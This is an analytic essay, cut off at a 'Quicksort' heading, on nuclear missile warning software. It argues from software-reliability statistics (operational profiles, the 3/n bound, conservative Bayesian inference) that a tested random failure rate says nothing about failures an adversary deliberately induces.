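# Why failure caused by an adversary cannot be certified as a random failure rate: the case of nuclear warning software

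## Nuclear warning software and what a failure rate says about it

Nuclear warning software turns signals from satellites and radars into reports of missile launches. National leaders would rely on those reports to decide, perhaps in only minutes, whether to use nuclear weapons. The best-documented system is that of the United States, which runs it partly with Canada through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD).

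Engineers who build software on which lives depend, such as software for aircraft or chemical plants, often express their trust in it as a failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A regulator or customer can then certify the system, which means formally accepting, on stated evidence, that it meets a stated requirement. But a failure rate describes chance events, so it assumes that inputs arrive without regard to whether they make the software fail. An adversary, who chooses inputs or alters the system to make it fail, violates that assumption. How useful the rate remains depends on what it originally measured and on what a warning system has to do.

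### The warning chain

Missile warning starts with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which detect the heat of a missile's engines in the first minutes of flight. An older constellation, the Defense Support Program, did the same from the 1970s until September 2026, when the US Space Force sent the program's last two satellites to a graveyard orbit (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). On the ground, seven large radars track missiles and orbiting objects by their radio echoes. Under Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), which assigns these duties, the data go to missile warning centers and the NORAD command center, where staff assess them and inform the US president, the secretary of defense, the Canadian prime minister and senior commanders.

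The software and the operators who run it sit between the sensors and those staff. US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, described their work in a 2011 instruction that it later released in redacted form. Hayes (2026) reproduces the main passages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*. The first step, detection, is to pick out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. The second, discrimination, is to work out from features such as location and direction whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. The third, notification, is to send the result to the command centers, by voice or from computer to computer. Parts of the instruction may be out of date, but Hayes judges that the basic design still holds.

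People then decide what the report means. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how this worked during the Cold War. While the Pentagon's command center opened a conference call, the NORAD command director contacted sensor sites around the world, then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. Staff did this routinely for foreign launches. They need more than one kind of sensor because the satellites' outputs, in the words of Space Operations Command, "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The radars, which work on a different physical principle, help confirm the report.

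This chain can go wrong in two dangerous ways. In a false alarm, the system reports an attack that is not happening, and leaders may launch a real one in response. NORAD's computers produced false indications of attack in 1979 and 1980. In a missed attack, the system fails to report an attack that is happening, and leaders lose time in which they could have protected people, moved forces or retaliated. Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For example, a detector set to react to fainter signals misses fewer launches but lets through more noise. Strategic Command acknowledged in its instruction that this balance is adjustable but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Hayes points out that it also sets the balance differently for different users. Troops within reach of short-range missiles get the fastest possible warning, with more false reports,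 while warning of a strategic attack has to be as nearly error-free as the system can make it.

Operators sift through more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article for Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm. That works out to five or six real events a month. The false ones are false tracks, which operators dismiss long before anyone reports an attack to a president, and are not false alarms in the sense used above. A real event can be any missile launch in the world.

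### Machine learning in missile warning

Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, is now used in this chain. It is harder to establish how much it is used, because much of the public evidence comes from companies with products to sell.

The clearest case of a fielded system is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the new ground software for the infrared satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted its data-processing part for operational use on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. The developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said that the new processing made the system more sensitive, so that it could detect stealthier threats sooner and track them longer. Space Systems Command's announcement of the same delivery described better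 sensor processing and faster threat detection but did not mention AI. The claim about machine learning therefore rests on the developer's word, and SciTec did not say which judgements depend on it. Under the 2022 directive, the 11th develops new applications and tries out experimental ones, while a different squadron, the 2nd, runs the main SBIRS control station. FORGE's arrival at the 11th therefore does not show that warnings now pass through a learned program on their way from a satellite to the president.

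Another project aimed to filter out false tracks with software that scores each track on dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. Sodders reported a trial on more than 100,000 tracks in which the software cut the false ones by 80% and discarded no real one. At the ratio of false to real tracks in daily operations, that would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one. The absence of discarded real tracks is also weaker evidence than the trial's size suggests. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real, but if the trial had the same mix as daily operations, only about 80 were.

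It is also unclear what the filter does with a track it rejects. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching the operators. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which was building the software, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that a doubtful track would still go to the operator, marked as probably not a missile. An operator could then still catch a real launch that the filter had wrongly rejected, whereas under Sodders's description the operator would not see it. The Space Force expected to accept the filter in early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a November essay for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still discusses the filter as something that could help operators if it succeeds.

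In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, invited companies to propose AI software that fuses radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) covered the call on 11 September, and bids were due on the 24th. In the project, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software would issue alerts with confidence scores. Those alerts would feed workflows in which an analyst makes the decision, workflows that a human only supervises, and fully automated workflows. DIU requires the software to display data within five seconds of their arrival, and preferably within two, but it set no numerical limit on errors. Bidders must provide "high-confidence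 notifications", but DIU lets them decide how high that confidence should be. The call concerns space and missile threats in general and does not single out nuclear warning, so it shows where military demand is heading more than what will enter the nuclear chain.

Other uses exist only as proposals. Agahi suggests AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a broken sensor from odd readings. She describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks.

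### Where the chance comes from

A fault is a defect in a program, such as a wrong instruction or a case nobody thought of. A failure occurs when the running program gives a wrong output. A fault can remain in a program for decades without causing a failure, because it has no effect until an input triggers it. A program's failure region is the set of all inputs for which its output is dangerously wrong. For a warning program, this region consists of inputs from quiet skies that it would report as an attack and inputs from real attacks that it would fail to report.

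Physical parts wear out, and an engineer who has watched a thousand bearings wear can estimate how soon the next one will fail. Software does not wear out, and a program given the same input in the same state always produces the same result. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) conclude that failure rates make sense for physical parts but not for software, and that a program's reliability is either one or zero. They quote Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, two specialists in software reliability, who agree that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. But Ladkin and Littlewood argue that a probability of failure is still justified because nobody knows when those circumstances will recur.

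On this view, which most of reliability theory shares, the randomness lies in the stream of inputs and not in the program. The name for a description of that stream is the operational profile: the probability distribution over the inputs that a system will meet in use. Write Q(x) for the probability that the profile gives to input x, and F for the failure region. The probability that the program fails on one input is then

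P(failure) = the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

The failure rate is the total probability that the profile Q assigns to the failure region F. The program determines F, but Q depends on the world outside the program.

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails when called on once. It suits equipment that waits for a rare event, such as an emergency shutdown system. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and it suits equipment that runs continuously. If n inputs arrive each hour, the failure rate is n times P(failure). A warning system needs both measures, because it could raise a false alarm in any hour but can miss an attack only when there is one. Each measure holds only under a stated profile. The profile for false alarms covers peacetime skies, and the profile for missed attacks covers the ways an enemy might attack.

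*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a case that shows how strongly the figures depend on the profile. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of input values switches on. In that mode, the program gives output that is useful to a technician but wrong for the software's actual job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a program has no other fault, receives 1,000 inputs an hour, and returns to normal after one wrong output. At its first site, the combination occurs by accident once in a trillion inputs. A new customer installs the identical program at a site where the combination occurs once in 100,000 inputs.

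| | First site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the combination, per input | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Inputs per hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² |
| Average time between failures | about 114,000 years | about 4 days |

The failure rate has risen ten-million-fold with no change to the code. The two profiles differ on only about one input in 100,000, so an engineer who compared a few thousand inputs from each site would probably notice no difference. This is why Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the future profile must be identical, not just similar, to the one used to obtain the figures.

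Daniels and Tudor raise a further objection, about memory. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on run 65,536. The program works perfectly until then and is certain to fail on that run, so its chance of failure is not constant, as the usual mathematics requires. A program that mishandles 29 February could likewise run without a failure for 35,040 hours from March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020. The standard answer is to count the stored state and the clock as part of the input. That works well for a reactor protection system, which returns to the same starting state after each use. For software that runs continuously, the input becomes the entire history since it was last switched on. Ladkin analyses an operating system this way and finds that no such history is likely to occur twice, which makes it close to impossible to show that past and future profiles match. Warning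 software looks more like the operating system than the reactor protection system, because it runs continuously and builds up tracks over time.

### What a failure rate takes for granted

Anyone who quotes a failure rate for a program assumes that the operational profile stays fixed, that the tests or past use behind the figure were representative of that profile, that somebody recognised every failure, and that the system has not changed since. Ladkin and Littlewood want the documents that support a safety claim to show that the conditions behind its statistics hold, not just list the hours of operation. All four assumptions are hard to meet in missile warning, even without an adversary.

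The input profile changes over time. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and Sodders lists new satellites and world events among the reasons to expect more of both real and false tracks. Small changes in the profile can cause serious failures. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after its builders reused software that had flown without trouble on Ariane 4. A profile can also omit an input that nobody knew the program used. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

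Representative evidence is easier to get for false alarms than for missed attacks. Every day without an attack adds to the record on false alarms, but there is no record of how the software performs in a nuclear missile attack, because nobody has ever launched one. Evidence on missed attacks has to come from test launches, wars fought with conventional missiles and simulations, and how well these represent a nuclear attack is a matter of judgement.

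Some failures are also hard to recognise. A false alarm becomes apparent within the hour, when no warheads land. But if a filter discards the track of a real missile on a test flight, the mistake is discovered only if another sensor detected the launch and somebody compares the two. Ladkin adds that one failure can mask another, and that masked failures must also be counted.

Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, on the hardware used in the test. Each new version needs new evidence unless the engineers can justify carrying over the old evidence. In modern practice, however, the software keeps changing. SciTec presents its ability to "continuously deliver enhancements into the operational system" as a strength of FORGE, and Stengel expects to add new foreign weapons to the false-track filter's training data as they appear. These updates are sensible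 responses to a changing threat, but after each one, the failure rate established for the previous version no longer applies.

### Typical targets

The most widely used numbers come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
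|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Aviation is stricter still. American and European regulators want any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Failure rates below roughly one in ten million per hour, a range that includes the aviation figure and the hourly bands of SIL 3 and SIL 4, are called ultra-high reliability. To show by testing alone that a program fails no more than once in a given number of hours, testers must run it without a failure for several times that many hours.

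None of these targets applies directly to software. Ladkin notes that the numbers in IEC 61508 cover only random failures of the whole safety function, including its hardware. The standard classes software failures as systematic and recommends development methods instead of setting a rate. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software, goes further. Daniels and Tudor quote its statement that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Ladkin and Littlewood find the position of IEC 61508 odd. They argue that if a function may fail no more than once in ten million hours, and cannot work when its software fails, then the software must be at least that reliable, even if the standard sets no number for it. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it provides no way to check whether the software is that reliable.

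No numerical target for either error in nuclear warning software seems to be public. Space Operations Command requires warning to be "reliable, unambiguous, timely, continuous, and accurate". The 2011 instruction uses almost the same words and adds that there is little room for error. Classified figures may well exist, because Hayes describes an office within Strategic Command that checks warning systems against performance standards, and the military blacked out parts of the instruction before releasing it.

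## How much reliability testing can show when nobody is attacking

Testers usually cannot map a program's failure region, because the program has too many possible inputs, but they can draw inputs from the operational profile, run the program on them and count the failures. Even if all the assumptions behind a failure rate hold and nobody is trying to make the program fail, one copy would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years to demonstrate the reliability that aviation demands.

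### The basic bound

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each input, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). Testers who have seen n passes can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. If they count anything with a chance of 5% or less as surprising, they set e^(−np) equal to 0.05, which gives np = ln 20, or about 3. So n tests without a failure support, at 95% confidence, the claim that

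p is at most about 3/n.

At 99% confidence, ln 100 replaces ln 20, so the bound becomes 4.6/n. The same formulas hold with hours in place of tests if the program runs continuously and fails at a constant rate. Ladkin tabulates the results for the levels in IEC 61508, and the table below extends them to the aviation figure.

| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
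| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 460 million hours (52,000 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what the 95% means. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test record this long with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the program meets the bound is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests.

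Testing can support the claims about failures per demand. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, relies on software to shut down its reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that figure. After they licensed the reactor, extensive testing on representative demands supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

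Claims about failure rates per hour are much harder to support by testing. Testers can run many copies side by side and add up the hours, but Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that the software will run for two hours. Some faults, such as the overflowing counter in their example, appear only in a long run. Extra copies therefore save time only if each one runs for as long as the software will in service.

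### Waiting for failures and removing bugs

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA model flight software as a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability p. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − e^(−Kpt).

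Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a program's first failure. They chose a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A program that just meets this target runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
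| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures understate the testing needed, since a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Developers fix each bug they find, and a reliability growth model can extrapolate the improvement to predict how reliable the program will be after the last fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, and the fitted trend implied that each further fix would divide it by about four. At ten inputs a second, the target requires a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the trend reaches after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in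 about 107 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued.

Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, tracked a military-style command and control system through 130 failures. After the 40th failure, the total time spent testing was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. An IBM study reproduced in Littlewood (2000), *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that about a third of the faults in some large systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Finding one of those faults takes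 a great deal of testing, and removing it barely changes the failure rate.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood advises, as a precaution, treating the program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then, which resets n in the 3/n bound to zero.

Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of the software and multiplying their failure probabilities. They rejected this shortcut because showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as the original problem.

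### What the assessor believed beforehand

The 3/n bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses what the assessor believed before the tests. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini examined whether this approach would allow stronger claims.

They first considered an assessor with no useful knowledge, who treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. A program with rate λ has a probability e^(−λt) of surviving another t hours. Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

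P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for a year without a failure therefore has a 50:50 chance of lasting another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another ten. To have a 50:50 chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also asked how much prior belief would make up for a short test. Suppose an assessor has tested a program for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In their examples, the assessor had to give the program a 46% to 50% chance of lasting that long before seeing any test results, so the tests added almost nothing.

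Such a belief would need its own evidence, most obviously the developers' record. But if a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. "Success" here means that the finished program was ultra-reliable, which few developers have ever been able to check. Combining the developers' record with test results helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to bring assessors much closer to demonstrating ultra-high reliability.

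Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence in the results now depended on whether the test equipment was faithful and detected every wrong answer. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's whole protection system. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence its assessors can collect. They had never set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had often credited them with one.

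### Faster tests and smaller claims

A reliability requirement per hour or per mission takes less time to test if the system receives few inputs during that hour or mission and testers can run each input quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for one copy if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. It is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in service, 1,900 years at one input a minute, 32 years at one an hour, and 16 days at one a month.

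So testing can establish ultra-high reliability if a system is slow enough. But the application determines how often inputs arrive, and engineers cannot slow down an aircraft's flight controls to make them easier to test. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, and checking each answer can take longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli therefore regard their own figures as optimistic. Even if a system received one input a minute and testers could run it a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug by the growth method would take between 19 and 66 years.

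Rob Ashmore of the British defence ministry's research laboratory recommends measuring software reliability where practical and settling for modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if one mechanical part fails, with a probability of 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with a probability of 10⁻². Engineers often enter an absurdly low failure probability for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, and conclude that they should improve the first mechanical part. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, and the program and its backup fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, which is a larger risk than the first part. Engineers can therefore catch this mistake with only a rough estimate of the software's reliability.

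Automation makes such estimates practical. At 99% confidence, supporting a claim of one failure in a million demands takes 4.6 million tests. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so an ordinary 32-core computer would need less than ten minutes. For a small control algorithm, the team could try every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which the same machine could cover within a day. Testing every input removes the need for an operational profile.

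Ashmore's method requires a test oracle, a trustworthy way to determine the right answer for each input. Running the oracle took most of the computing time in his tests. The method also works much better for software that answers separate demands than for software that runs continuously. For continuously running software, supporting a claim of one failure in a million hours takes 4.6 million hours of testing, or about 525 years on one copy, which Ashmore describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

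### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who has good reason to trust a program can also start from that trust. Bayesian statistics needs a complete prior, which means stating how likely every possible failure rate is, and few experts can do that honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, Bishop and colleagues ask the expert for just one statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005", and calculate with the most pessimistic prior that fits it.

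Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program's probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts 99% of the probability on exactly 0.0005 and 1% on a program that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0105, 21 times the expert's bound. In general, an expert with doubt x that the failure probability is within a bound y can claim only a failure probability of x + y − xy. To claim one failure in 1,000 demands without testing, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the probability is at most one in 10,000.

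Testing soon rules out the worst possibilities. After 50 demands without a failure, the figure in the example falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057, whereas the 3/n bound would support a claim no better than 0.06 from the same tests. Nearly all the difference comes from the expert's initial confidence, so the result is only as reliable as the grounds for that confidence. Bishop and colleagues show that the method's figure can never fall below the expert's own 0.0005, however many tests the program passes, unless the expert gives some probability to the program having no faults.

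### Self-driving vehicles

Much of the recent work on these methods concerns self-driving vehicles, whose makers face the same shortage of test time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the required test driving to a feasible amount if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the vehicle. But they cannot base that confidence on an assumption that the software has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that assumption for self-driving software because such software relies on imperfect machine learning.

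Road testing alone would take millions or billions of miles to show that a vehicle is reliable, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025). The industry therefore prefers to test vehicles in selected dangerous situations, often in simulation. This finds some faults sooner, but testers can estimate the probability of failure only if they know how often each kind of situation occurs on real roads.

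The simulator may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into chance variation in the simulated tests, chance variation in the real ones, and the simulator's own bias. More testing reduces the chance variation but not the bias. In their invented example, a vehicle has a near miss in 17 of 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%, and the simulator passes only after engineers improve it. Real failures may also be so rare that the road sample contains none, in which case a simulator that wrongly shows none could pass the check.

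Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets a vehicle carry out its planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Its two possible errors, intervening needlessly and failing to intervene when it should, closely parallel a false alarm and a missed attack. Their assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure of a somewhat weaker bound.

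Whether the records distinguish the two kinds of error matters a great deal once the monitor has made an error, but not before. Suppose the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who lumps the two kinds together would calculate that roughly ten billion further correct decisions restore the lost confidence, while one who counts them separately would need about ten trillion. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never intervene needlessly, no number is enough after a needless intervention, because the most pessimistic reading is that this monitor is not a good one.

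Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent, the confidence the assessor can justify rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. An unreliable monitor can have a very long clean record if conditions stay easy, so beyond some point further correct decisions no longer count in the monitor's favour.

### False alarms and missed attacks

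By the 3/n bound, T peacetime years without a false alarm support a claim, at 95% confidence, that false alarms are on average at least T/3 years apart. If FORGE's data-processing part ran for its first operational year with no false alarms and no code changes, that record would support a claim of at most about three false alarms a year. Forty years without a false alarm on unchanged software would support a claim of at most about one every 13 years.

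Carmakers can collect evidence faster by putting more vehicles on the road, but extra copies of the warning software would all be processing data about the same events. Replaying old sensor data through a new version at high speed is a useful check on the changes, but the replays contain no new launches or auroras, so they do not count as additional years of operation. Salako and Muhammad's result about easy conditions also applies, because a long quiet period provides little evidence of how the software would behave in a crisis with many launches.

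A missed attack is a failure on demand, which at first seems easier to test for. If the software detected all of 3,000 simulated attacks, that would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that it misses at most one attack in 1,000. Even if each simulation took an hour, one computer could run them all in about four months. In this respect the software resembles Butler and Finelli's slow system, which receives few inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test.

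The 3,000 simulations must also represent real attacks. Zhao and colleagues check a simulator against a sample of real events, but there are no real nuclear missile attacks to sample. Test launches can confirm parts of the simulation, such as how a missile's engine appears to a satellite, but any remaining error would bias the results, and running more simulated attacks would not reduce that bias. Replacing an older warning system does not avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini write that the risk of an alarm system depends on both kinds of error and on the training of its operators, and they conclude that a new alarm is easy to assess only if it behaves almost exactly like the old one. FORGE's developer, however, promotes it as more sensitive than its predecessor.

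Without an adversary, the main limit is how much representative evidence testers can gather. The 3/n bound falls towards zero as n grows, so enough testing on inputs that represent the operational profile could in principle establish any failure rate above zero.

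## What changes when an adversary chooses the inputs

Testers draw inputs from the operational profile, but an adversary has no reason to. So even a failure rate that testers have established beyond doubt sets no upper limit on how often the program fails under attack.

### The argument

The argument has five premises.

1. A failure rate holds only for a stated operational profile.
2. An adversary selects inputs because they cause failure.
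3. The profile under attack therefore differs from the tested one, and it depends on the failure region itself.
4. Testing does not rule out a failing input that the adversary could get the system to receive.
5. The adversary may be able to find such an input and deliver it.

If all five hold, the tested rate sets no upper bound on failure under attack.

In ordinary use, the operational profile Q and the failure region F have unrelated causes. Q depends on weather, satellites and foreign test launches, while F depends on programmers' mistakes, so nothing steers the inputs towards F. An adversary replaces Q with another distribution, and the more the adversary knows about F, the more probability they can place on it.

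A reachable input is one that a given adversary is able to cause the system to receive. Write Q′ for any distribution over inputs that the adversary can impose. The quantity that matters under attack is

P(worst) = the largest value, over all such Q′, of the sum of Q′(x) over every x in F.

An adversary who can send any reachable input can send the same one every time. P(worst) is therefore 1 if at least one reachable input is certain to make the program fail, and 0 if no reachable input makes it fail, regardless of the tested failure rate. Daniels and Tudor's view that a program's reliability is either one or zero is right for this quantity, although most of reliability theory rejects it for accidents. P(worst) falls between 0 and 1 only when chance plays a part after the adversary has acted, for example when sensor noise alters the input on its way to the program.

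A failure rate is an average-case claim about how often a system fails over a distribution of inputs. The statement that P(worst) is 0 is a worst-case claim, so it must hold for every input in a stated set. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) expresses a similar difference in a formal logic where each "possible world" is a dataset. A test checks whether a property, such as an error rate below 5%, holds in one world. Passing it does not establish a stronger formula that requires the property to hold in every world accessible from that one.

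Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, propose a worst-case standard for software used in criminal trials, such as programs that match DNA. A program passes only if it performs acceptably on every distribution in a family that the defence lawyers choose. They imagine a program that is correct on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. Its average accuracy does not help a defendant whose sample falls in the 1%. But they also warn lawyers against trivial choices, such as a distribution that contains only one input, on which the program is known to fail. That restriction makes sense in court, because nobody selected the defendant's sample to fool the program. In security, such a distribution accurately describes an attack, provided the adversary can deliver that input.

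The tested rate keeps its meaning for accidents. Suppose an adversary supplies a fraction a of the inputs and the ordinary world supplies the rest. Then

P(failure) = (1 − a) × P(failure under Q) + a × P(failure under Q′).

Testing on the operational profile limits the rate of accidental failures but leaves the rate of failures caused by an adversary unknown. Suppose a program fails on one ordinary input in a trillion, and an adversary who knows a failing input supplies one input in a million. The program then fails on about one input in a million. Nearly all of those failures come from the attack, while accidental failures remain as rare as the tests indicated.

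### One failing input in a trillion

Suppose a program has a trillion possible inputs, all equally likely in ordinary use, and fails on exactly one of them. At ten inputs a second, it would run for about 3,200 years on average before failing. Its failure rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the SIL 3 band and counts as ultra-high reliability.

| Who chooses the inputs | Inputs needed, on average | Time at ten a second |
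|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary use) | 1 trillion | 3,200 years |
| An adversary who guesses blindly | 1 trillion | 3,200 years |
| An adversary who can halve the candidates with each probe | About 40 | 4 seconds |
| An adversary who knows the failing input | 1 | A tenth of a second |

A blind adversary who never repeats a guess cuts the average to 1,600 years. To do much better, the adversary needs to learn more from each guess than whether it caused a failure. Suppose just one of the about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit patterns causes the failure, and the program takes slightly longer to respond for each input bit that matches it. The adversary can then work out the pattern one bit at a time by timing the responses.

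Testers who choose inputs at random are in the same position as the blind adversary. A billion random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failing input. A 95% chance of finding it would require three trillion tests, which would take about 9,500 years at ten a second. The program and its failure rate are the same in every row of the table, and only the adversary's information differs.

An adversary also chooses when the failure happens. In his foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), Schneier contrasts random faults with an intelligent opponent who tries to make things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". A failure rate counts all failures equally, but a false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack.

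### Quicksort

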